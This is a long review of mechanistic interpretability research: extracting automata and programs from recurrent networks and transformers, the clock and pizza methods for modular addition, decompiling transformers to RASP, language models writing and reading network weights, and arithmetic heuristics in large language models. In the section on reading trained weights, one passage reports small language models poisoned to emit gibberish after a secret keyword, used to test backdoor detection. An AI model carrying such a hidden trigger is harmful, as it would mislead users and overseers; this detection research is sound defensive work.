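Whether the chaotic network is a good guide to trained ones depends on whether small errors in the hidden state grow or shrink. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that a network can be built in which they shrink. It has one more hidden unit than the automaton has states, and all its weights are H, −H or 0. Leaving out the smaller influences between units, each unit follows the rule

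new x = 1 / (1 + e^((H/2)(1 − 2x)))

With H = 8, a unit that should be off but has drifted up to 0.2 goes to 0.083, then 0.034, then 0.024, and settles at about 0.021. A unit that starts above 0.5 settles at about 0.979. If H is below 4, every unit ends up at 0.5 and the network loses its state.

Omlin and Giles encoded a random automaton with 100 states in this way and tested the network on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made no errors once H was above 6.3, and their proof guarantees correct answers at every length when H is 10.4. They proved only that such networks exist and do not claim that training can find them.

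In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues start from a network that already imitates a finite-state machine exactly. They show that its reachable hidden states fall into finitely many groups of equivalent states, with the same transitions as the machine's own states. In their experiments, when a symbol left the machine in the same state, reading that symbol repeatedly usually drew the network's nearby hidden states toward a fixed point. They also report Mike Casey's results for networks with some noise. Such a network must have an attracting region for every loop in the automaton, and dividing its hidden-state space into small enough cells will always separate the automaton's states.

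So if a network recognises a regular language robustly, extraction can in principle recover the right automaton, and Kolen's objection applies to networks that lack this robustness. Some trained networks appear to have it. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained networks only on short strings and found that they often classified every test string correctly, up to a length of 1,000. Tiňo and colleagues describe other networks, in which regions of hidden states behave like the states of an automaton on short strings but gradually break down on long ones. The correct automaton can still be extracted from such a network, which helps explain how an extracted automaton can do better than the network itself.

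A finite set of states can also be the wrong thing to look for. If a network keeps a count, as the LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ did, dividing its state space into cells will split the counter's values into arbitrary groups.

Joshua Michalenko and colleagues (2019) took networks trained on known regular languages and tried to decode the state of each language's minimal automaton from the network's hidden state with a simple function. The decoder often could not distinguish every state, but it could recover small groups of them, which the researchers called superstates. Decoding shows that the hidden state contains this information, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

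### Extraction by questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. A membership question is whether a particular string is in the language. An equivalence question is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer includes a string that the automaton gets wrong.

For example, L* can learn the language of binary strings without three 0s in a row. It first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. All three are in the language, so its first hypothesis is a one-state automaton that accepts everything. If 000 is returned as a counterexample, L* then queries the prefixes of 000 followed by various suffixes.

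| String so far | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

Each distinct row becomes a state, which gives the correct four states. The row for the string 1 would be the same as the row for the empty string, so a 1 at the start leaves the automaton in its starting state.

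Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied L* to recurrent networks in another 2018 paper. Membership questions can be answered by running the network on the string, but equivalence questions are difficult because there are infinitely many strings to compare. They therefore built a second, rough automaton by dividing the hidden states into a few cells. Whenever it disagreed with the automaton from L* about a string, they ran the network to see which was right. If the automaton from L* was wrong, they gave L* the string as a counterexample. If the rough one was wrong, they split one of its cells, so the cells became smaller only where necessary.

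The counterexamples also exposed errors in networks that had seemed perfect. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses got all its training and test strings right, but the search soon found that it accepted strings such as 25.net, which has no @ sign. For balanced brackets, which no finite-state machine can check at every depth, L* produced a series of candidate automata that allowed deeper and deeper nesting.

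An automaton obtained this way describes the network's answers, which the network may compute by a different method. L* aims for the smallest automaton that gives the same answers, so it would extract the same two-state machine from any network that computes parity correctly, whether the network flips a state or counts the ones. Weiss and her colleagues examined hidden states only to find counterexamples.

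### From hidden states to Python code

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a network's method as well as its answers. Their system, MIPS, turns a recurrent network into a finite-state machine and then into a Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task with perfect accuracy. It then rewrites the hidden state in simpler coordinates without changing the outputs, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Next it groups the hidden states into clusters and looks for a code in which each cluster stands for a few bits or whole numbers. It uses this code to write the network as a lookup table, then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table.

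When the task was adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carried bit. The finished program uses the carrying procedure taught in school, but in base 2. At each position, it takes the two input bits and the carried bit, outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are.

Whether a person can read the extracted program can depend on the choice of coordinates. Michaud and colleagues give two programs extracted from a network that sums the last five numbers it has read. In the program produced without the simplification, the five variables are mixtures of these numbers, updated with lines such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480". In the simplified program, each variable holds one of the last five numbers and passes it on to the next variable.

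MIPS produced a completely accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already removed the tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the other 30 networks worked, but MIPS failed to read them. The networks were very small, with 1 to 81 numbers in the hidden state, and one number was enough for 16 tasks.

Some failures came from noise or from distortions in how the network stored whole numbers. These made a few entries in the lookup table wrong, so no short formula could fit the table. This happened when the task was to subtract the previous number's absolute value from the current number's. In other cases the network used a continuous quantity, for example to report the most frequent digit so far, but MIPS assumes that all states are discrete. Michaud and colleagues described many of the failures as narrow.

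A program from MIPS is better evidence of mechanism than an automaton from L*, because the program's variables come from the network's own hidden states. But searching for the smallest possible network probably helped MIPS, since a larger network has room for redundant or tangled methods.

### Numbers, brackets and real languages

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to inputs that a short list of symbols cannot represent, using automata whose transitions are labelled with intervals of numbers. The method records many runs of a network, arranges them in a tree, and merges points in the tree that have similar hidden states and the same output. The paper tests it on versions of Tomita's languages in which the numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and the negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. The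 extracted automata have between one and four states. On the original Tomita languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test, even where one network was slightly inaccurate. But the method needs someone to divide the numbers into classes beforehand, and in these tests the right division was known.

Nested structures such as brackets call for automata that work on trees. An earlier method assumed that the network accepts only strings in which every opening bracket has a partner, so it never tested the network on any others. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, test those too. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the earlier method gave an automaton with 2 states, while theirs gave one with up to 53. The additional states describe how the transformer handles unbalanced strings, some of which it wrongly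 accepts. The 2-state automaton leaves out these errors, which would make the transformer appear to have learned the language.

Da Silva and Yovine's method works for any architecture because it uses only the network's accept-or-reject answers. They test each proposed automaton against the network on random trees. To be 95 per cent confident that a first proposal disagrees with the network on less than 1 per cent of trees, they need 369 trees without a disagreement. The guarantee covers only trees drawn in the same way, and the automaton can still be wrong on inputs that the sampling rarely produces.

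Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) apply clustering to real language data in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. A transducer is an automaton that also produces output. Given "run" and a list of grammatical features, for example, theirs produce "runs". The extracted transducers were as accurate as handwritten ones for Tajik (94 per cent) and Cebuano (87 per cent), but for Swahili they reached only 53 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the handwritten one. An expert took about 40 hours to write a transducer by hand.

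Ginn and colleagues wanted to obtain good transducers, the use of extraction that Kolen accepted. They changed the training so that the networks would form clear clusters, and they used simple one-layer networks because transducers are harder to extract from LSTMs and GRUs. Their results are therefore only weak evidence about what ordinary training produces.

### When the automaton describes the source

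In all these cases, the string determined the automaton's state, and the network had to identify that state. A hidden Markov model, by contrast, generates text by moving at random between a few hidden states and emitting symbols with probabilities that depend on its current state. Even a perfect reader of the text can only work out how likely each state is. This set of probabilities is called a belief.

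Suppose a source has two states, A and B. It writes a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and after each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. A reader who begins with no information gives A a probability of 0.5. After a 1, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.8, and the chance of a switch then lowers it to 0.74. A second 1 raises it to 0.84, and a 0 after that lowers it to 0.55. The source has only two states, but the reader's belief can take infinitely many values, because different histories generally lead to different beliefs.

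Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the output of such a source with three states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and for this source the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer had 64 activations at each position in the text. The researchers recovered the fractal using a linear map from these activations to the triangle, and the fractal became clearer as training went on. For another source, the activations also distinguished beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead.

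We can get an automaton of almost any size by cutting this space into cells, and no size is the right one. Kolen's objection therefore applies here even though the network is not chaotic. A small automaton could still predict the text fairly well, because old differences between beliefs shrink as more symbols are read. In the two-state example, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 are only 0.07 apart after three more 1s. But this automaton would only approximate the updating of beliefs, and the automaton that produced the text would describe something outside the network.

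Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on sources that have no finite hidden Markov model but have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory. They found that the activations followed that description, so a network need not represent its source in terms of ordinary states.

The geometry of beliefs does not show how the network calculates them. A recurrent network could apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention has to combine information from many positions at once. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) studied this in transformers trained on a family of three-state sources. They found that the attention heads added up separate contributions from earlier symbols, which only approximates the correct belief. They adapted the equations for ideal prediction to this restriction and could then predict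 the attention patterns and the shapes the activations formed.

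## Algorithms recovered from transformers trained on one task

The best-known algorithm researchers have recovered from trained weights adds numbers modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units to do this, then worked out how it got its answers. Later researchers have revised parts of this account and applied similar methods to other tasks.

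### Adding numbers as angles

Numbers modulo 113 can be represented as positions of a hand on a dial. At frequency k, each unit moves the hand k/113 of a turn, so the number a corresponds to an angle of 2πka/113. Adding 113 moves the hand exactly k whole turns, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 share the same position. Adding two numbers modulo 113 therefore amounts to adding their angles.

For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the hand for 70 is at 980/113 of a turn, which is eight whole turns and 76/113. The hand for 60 is at 49/113, ignoring whole turns. Adding 76/113 and 49/113 gives 125/113, or one whole turn and 12/113, which is the same position as the hand for 17.

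The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to combine them with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For the two angles above, the first identity gives (−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) = 0.786, the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.

In the trained network, the embedding (the table that turns each input number into activations) supplies the cosines and sines of the two inputs at a few frequencies. The attention heads and ReLU units combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The output weights then give every possible answer c a score:

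score(c) = the sum of cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/113 ) over the chosen frequencies k

Each of these cosines expands into cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C, where C is the angle for c. Because cos C and sin C are fixed numbers for each answer, the network can store them as weights.

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each contributes to the scores of four possible answers to 70 + 60, if all five count equally.

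| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes 17 from 25, because eight steps bring its hand almost back to where it started. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, higher frequencies give sharper peaks but have them at more than one answer. Only the correct answer, 17, is at a peak for all five frequencies. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, score about half as much.

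### Removing frequencies

Repeating patterns in the activations first suggested this method, but other methods could produce them too, so Nanda and colleagues checked the individual steps. The weights between the ReLU units and the 113 answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of the total size. Each pattern is paired with one direction in the units' activations. Along these ten directions, the cosines and sines of the summed angles explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation.

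Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the network. When they removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others made the network slightly better. The formula for the scores explained 95 per cent of their variation. When they used the formula in place of the network's own scores, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the 5 per cent that the formula leaves out seems to be mostly noise rather than a second method.

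These results also helped explain grokking, the delay between the network fitting its training pairs and getting new ones right, which lasted around 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the five frequencies left in and the loss with only those five taken out. Both changed gradually well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers. The jump came in the final phase, as weight decay shrank the network's weights and removed the memorised answers.

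*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between memorising the training examples and learning a general method. Weight decay favours the general method because it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights, while memorising needs larger weights with each added example. A network should therefore memorise if the training set is small enough. In the paper's experiments, networks that had learned the general method lost it after further training on a small set.

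### The clock and the pizza

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this method the "clock" and showed that similar transformers can learn another, the "pizza". The pizza method starts by averaging the two points on the dial instead of multiplying their cosines and sines. In the example, the points are at 76/113 and 49/113 of a turn, so their midpoint lies at an angle of 62.5/113 of a turn. Doubling this angle gives 125/113, the same sum as before.

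The midpoint is closer to the centre of the dial when the two points are further apart. On a dial with radius 1, it is 0.73 from the centre at frequency 14 and 0.31 at frequency 52. If the points were opposite each other, the midpoint would be at the centre and have no direction. A pizza network therefore has weak signals at some frequencies for some pairs, and has to rely on its other frequencies for those pairs. Its scores depend on both the sum of the two inputs and the difference between them, whereas a clock network's scores depend only on the sum. This difference in scores makes it possible to tell which method a network uses, even when both kinds give identical answers.

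Transformers with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. A small change in architecture can therefore change the algorithm a network learns, even when the function it computes stays the same. A network can also contain several methods at once, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes in its summary of this work.

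Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025) propose that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. The modulus 113 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors as 15 can, but each frequency gives something like an approximate remainder. Frequency 14 almost repeats every eight numbers, so it groups 17 with 9 and 25. If the answer is 17, the other frequencies rule out 9 and 25. On this account, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

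If this is right, the clock and the pizza are more detailed descriptions of the same algorithm. The abstract description helps predict how many frequencies a network will use. To predict which pairs will get weak scores, we still need to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 at first seemed to use a different, less readable method because they were analysed in the wrong coordinates. That analysis had found that they used nearly all the frequencies.

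Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network trained on multiplication also used only a few frequencies. A network that seems complicated may therefore be using a simple method that would be visible in coordinates nobody has found yet.

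### A dispute about permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the explanation to other groups, including the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix in such a way that multiplying two matrices combines the rearrangements. Chughtai and his co-authors proposed that the network gives answer c the score

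score(c) = trace( M(a) · M(b) · M(c)⁻¹ )

where M(a) is the matrix for a and the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the correct combination, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the dial and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), so this formula includes the earlier one. Different networks used different sets of matrices.

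Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied similar networks and gave a different explanation. If one rearrangement moves the ball under cup 1 to cup 3, and the next moves whatever is under cup 3 to cup 5, together they move the ball from cup 1 to cup 5. The 24 rearrangements that move cup 1's ball to cup 3 form a set called a coset. In this account, the network's units detect which cosets the inputs belong to, and the output adds up the answers consistent with those cosets, without multiplying any matrices.

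The two explanations are hard to separate because a unit that detects a coset also has a simple description in terms of the matrices. Finding the matrices' patterns in the weights therefore supports both.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) suggested a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. You can always prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, but this takes no understanding, so a good explanation should allow a shorter proof than that.

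Suppose a transformer has to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives nearly 17 million possible inputs. One possible explanation is that it attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. To test this, we can check how strongly attention favours the larger number in each of only 4,096 ordered pairs. We then need a limit on how much the remaining attention could change the output.

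Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched it more closely gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors the explanation did not cover. These errors may largely cancel out in a real network, but unless they can be explained, the proof has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction.

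Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this test to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. They could not derive a useful guarantee of accuracy from either of the two earlier explanations, so they looked for more structure in the weights and combined the explanations into a fuller account. For 45 per cent of their networks, they used this account to prove at least 95 per cent accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The other networks may work differently, or the proof may not be good enough to capture how they work.

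The ReLU units were the hardest part of the modular addition networks to summarise. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) found that in a network using the "pizza" algorithm, each unit in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a trigonometric curve, and the layer sums these areas to approximate the total area under the curve. A single formula with a bound on its error can therefore replace a separate check of each unit.

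A proof of this kind covers every possible input, whereas tests that swap activations usually cover only a sample. It also measures how much of the network's accuracy an explanation accounts for. But it does not rule out other explanations, since another could support an equally short proof.

### Two ways of following a series of rearrangements

Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas (2025) studied language models trained to combine a series of rearrangements, as in following a ball through many shuffles. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others that had already learned to predict text. They decoded information from the activations and replaced activations with those from other runs, and found that the models consistently learned one of two methods.

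One method resembles the tree construction that Liu and colleagues proved possible. The other first works out whether the rearrangements amount to an even or odd number of swaps, which is easier than working out the final order. For five objects, this narrows the 120 possible orders to 60, and the model then combines blocks to choose among them.

Models that used only the tree method usually learned faster and did better on longer series. The researchers could steer a model towards either method by first training it on a task that encouraged or discouraged the shortcut. Here ordinary training produces something close to a theoretical construction, though not always the same one. A model can also combine a general algorithm with a shortcut.

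### Rewriting a transformer as a program

In all these cases, people had to work out the method for each task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a largely automatic way to turn trained transformers into programs written in D-RASP, a version of RASP with softmax attention.

A transformer's layers all add their results to the same list of activations at each position, so information from different sources becomes mixed. D-RASP separates this information by using a different variable for each route it can take. For example, one variable might hold the symbols that head 2 in the first layer collected and head 3 in the fourth layer passed on. Under an assumption about layer normalisation, the translated program gives exactly the same outputs as the network.

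The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, a variable can stay where it is or pass through any of the heads, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Applying the layer's other units to each variable separately then doubles that number. The program starts with two variables, the symbol and its position, and has 2,000 by the fourth layer. Each of the four heads there can compare any variable with any other, which takes about 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines. The full program for one such network had 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a network with one layer.

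Layer normalisation divides the activations at each position by their spread. The spread depends on all the routes together, so each route's contribution depends on the others. Huang and colleagues assume that multiplying by fixed numbers can replace this division with almost no effect on the network's behaviour. They cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning can make language models meet this condition with little loss of performance.

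To shorten the program, the decompilation method attaches an adjustable switch to each part and trains the switches to turn off as much as possible while keeping the outputs close to the network's. It does this in stages to avoid writing out millions of lines. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices with standard operations, such as "is the same symbol" or "is one position earlier". A decompilation counts as successful if the program and the network make the same predictions at every scored position for at least 90 per cent of test inputs, so a successful program can still differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

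### The programs in the weights

Huang and colleagues reduced both the 56-line and the 16-million-line programs for finding the most common symbol in a string to the same three lines. Like the handwritten RASP program for majority, these lines use attention to find each symbol's share of the string and output the symbol with the largest share. The program for binary majority has the same form.

For copying strings in which no symbol repeats, the program uses attention twice. In simplified notation:

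```
before = aggregate(position == my_position - 1, token)
next = aggregate(before == my_token, token)
```

The first line labels each position with the symbol before it. The second finds the position whose label matches the current symbol and copies the symbol at that position. This is the copying rule that Hattie Zhou and colleagues had proposed, here recovered from trained weights.

A transformer that checks brackets nested at most four deep computes what shares of the input so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the special symbol that marks the beginning. This marker occurs exactly once, so its share is that of a single symbol. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The difference between the two kinds of bracket is 1/4, the same as the marker's share, so one bracket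 is still open. The transformer allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the marker's share, and allows the string to end if the difference is zero. A finite-state machine would instead have a state for each depth.

To sort numbers, the network finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. To count upwards, it uses attention to control where to start and stop, but it gets each next number from a table, stored as a matrix that pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on.

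### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it was at least 90 per cent accurate on the longest inputs.

| Kind of task | Tasks on which a network generalised | Successfully decompiled | Tasks on which none did | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
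| Algorithmic tasks (11) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (17) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. These results support the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they learn a short RASP-like program. The results do not show how often training finds such a program, because Huang and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for each task and kept the network that generalised best.

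Transformers that generalise well are also not always readable. Decompilation failed on five formal languages despite good generalisation, including Tomita's fourth language, the strings without three 0s in a row. The transformer trained on that language was fully accurate at every tested length, but it did not satisfy the assumption about layer normalisation. It may use a simple method that D-RASP could not separate into routes.

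Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of eight tasks. The networks that generalised were not always the ones that could be turned into programs. All ten networks that copied strings without repeated pairs of symbols generalised, but only seven could be turned into programs. None of the ten trained on three interleaved majority problems generalised, yet two could be turned into programs. Results on simpler tasks were very consistent. The ten networks that found the most common symbol had seven different patterns of connections after pruning, but they all gave the same program.

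A network can also be accurate on its training lengths without having a readable method for them. Six networks had nearly perfect accuracy up to 50 symbols and mostly failed on the longest inputs. When the program only had to match them up to 50 symbols, three met the assumption about layer normalisation, but the other three were far from meeting it. Huang and colleagues take such failures as evidence that these networks use complicated heuristics. That is plausible, but failing to find a program with one method is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method might have missed it.

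### Transformers designed to be readable

Researchers can also change the architecture so that training has to produce something readable. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which stores each variable as a single number in its own place and never overwrites old results or mixes them with new ones. Each attention head ends up copying one value from one position, and all arithmetic happens in small separate networks that usually take two inputs. Early in training, the choices of value, position and inputs are mixtures of the options, which the researchers gradually sharpen until only one option remains for each choice.

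After training, the method checks whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as copying the value three positions back or the largest of the last few values. For the small networks, a search program looks for formulas that match the inputs and outputs. These patterns and formulas are then combined into a short Python program. On tasks with discrete values, the method does about as well as MIPS, which extracts programs from recurrent networks, and it can also handle intermediate values that are not whole numbers.

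The networks learned to solve their tasks before their structure became fully discrete, so getting the answers right did not by itself make them readable. Zhang and colleagues could also get different but equivalent programs by changing the restrictions on the architecture. The extracted program therefore reflects the designers' choices as well as the task.

Another approach starts with a network whose weights already carry out a known algorithm. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start with an algorithm for recognising textures in images and limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights. They warn that without this limit, the weights can stop corresponding to the original algorithm, even though the architecture stays the same. With it, the original algorithm still roughly describes the trained network.

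### Language models that write weights

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) recounts that MIT researchers introduced the term "weight-space programming" in November 2026 for language models directly reading and writing other networks' weights. The researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a single reply and without running any code, wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout.

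*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with the original 517. They averaged 515 on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that the researchers had invented, so Astra had not simply remembered a network from its training data. The original report compared its result with a network of the same shape that scored 25 after ordinary training. That was probably a weak comparison, since well-tuned training has scored far higher on this game.

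The written network is a translated program. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and many of its units work like on/off switches. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network back into Python without running the network, and both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

The models do less well when they have no program to translate. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50 per cent of the time. Matching each image to the average image of each digit was right 82 per cent of the time, and a trained network of the same shape 97 per cent. Mehta and colleagues found a similar difference. All 26 of their runs with Claude Opus 5.5 on algorithmic tasks reached full accuracy, but its networks for language tasks relied on crude rules. The best one for classifying sentences as positive or negative used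 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that treats praise as criticism after words such as "not". *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing weights, concludes that this ability is still in its "infant phase".

### Reading weights that training produced

Networks that were not written as programs are much harder for language models to read. Astra and Opus 5.5 correctly named the game for all four trained networks in the original experiment, three times each. But Goworek and colleagues found that most of the relevant information was in the first layer, where the sizes of the weights show where objects appear on the board. A person can see much the same thing in a simple picture of these weights.

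They then trained networks on new games. In one, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra worked out the board's layout of nine holes and identified the game as Whac-A-Mole, but it didn't work out what the network's actions did and thought the player collected moles by stepping on them.

The same was true of small language models trained to write gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the poisoned text was present throughout training, but it never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

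*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether Opus 5.5 follows the calculations in image classifiers or relies on its knowledge of familiar datasets. One network sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of vehicles and animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Opus 5.5 still found which ones belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it assumed the usual order. In a network trained on satellite images, it gave the name "frog" to an output linked to a feature that responded most strongly to trees. These were mostly single runs with one model, but they show how a correct guess about a network's purpose can come from knowledge of common datasets.

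### What readable networks say about ordinary training

For games, the evidence suggests that ordinary training would not usually produce weights like those that language models write. Astra's Breakout network uses 4 per cent of its weights, with a typical size of 10, while a trained network uses nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested this more directly on an unpublished game. Networks with written weights played new levels well, but networks with the same architectures failed when trained from scratch. When training started from a working set of these readable weights, a single standard update removed most of the network's success.

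Networks whose weights were written rather than trained, like Tracr's transformers, can still help researchers test their tools. But a tool can pass by relying on zeros and on/off switches that trained networks rarely have. The transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled are better evidence about ordinary training, because nothing in their architecture or training objective favored a readable program.

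## How far large language models run on algorithms

The transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled had each learned a single task. A large language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and only a small part of that text is calculations. Arithmetic is still a good place to look for algorithms in these models, because people know exact methods for it and can check every answer. In most research on arithmetic in these models, the model has to answer without writing out any steps.

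### A bag of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide. They gave each model problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a different problem, to see which parts affected the answer.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward units in the second half of the network build up the answer. With everything outside this circuit fixed at its average activation, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. About 200 feed-forward units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

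Many of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Each unit contributes only a little, but several together can single out an answer. Suppose one unit raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those that end in 8. The correct answer, 158, is the only number whose score all three raise.

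Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one rule of this kind. They counted a match when the problems that activated a unit most overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule covers. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

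The rules explain the models' successes better than their mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find fewer matching units on problems the model got wrong, but found more, although these units gave the right answer slightly less total support. The 96 per cent figure applies to the circuit with its real activations, not to a model running idealised versions of the rules, so it is better evidence of where the calculation happens than of how it works.

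### Numbers on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models' activations for a number roughly follow a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with its positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

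To add 36 and 59, a model can add their positions on each dial, much as the small transformer did for addition modulo 113. On the dial of 10, 6 and 9 give 5, and on the dial of 100, 36 and 59 give 95. The dial of 100 would be enough by itself if the activations were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial of 10, so the model can use that dial to correct small errors in the last digit.

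Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process through GPT-J's 28 layers.

1. The network represents each number as a helix at its own position in the text.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position.
3. Feed-forward units in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
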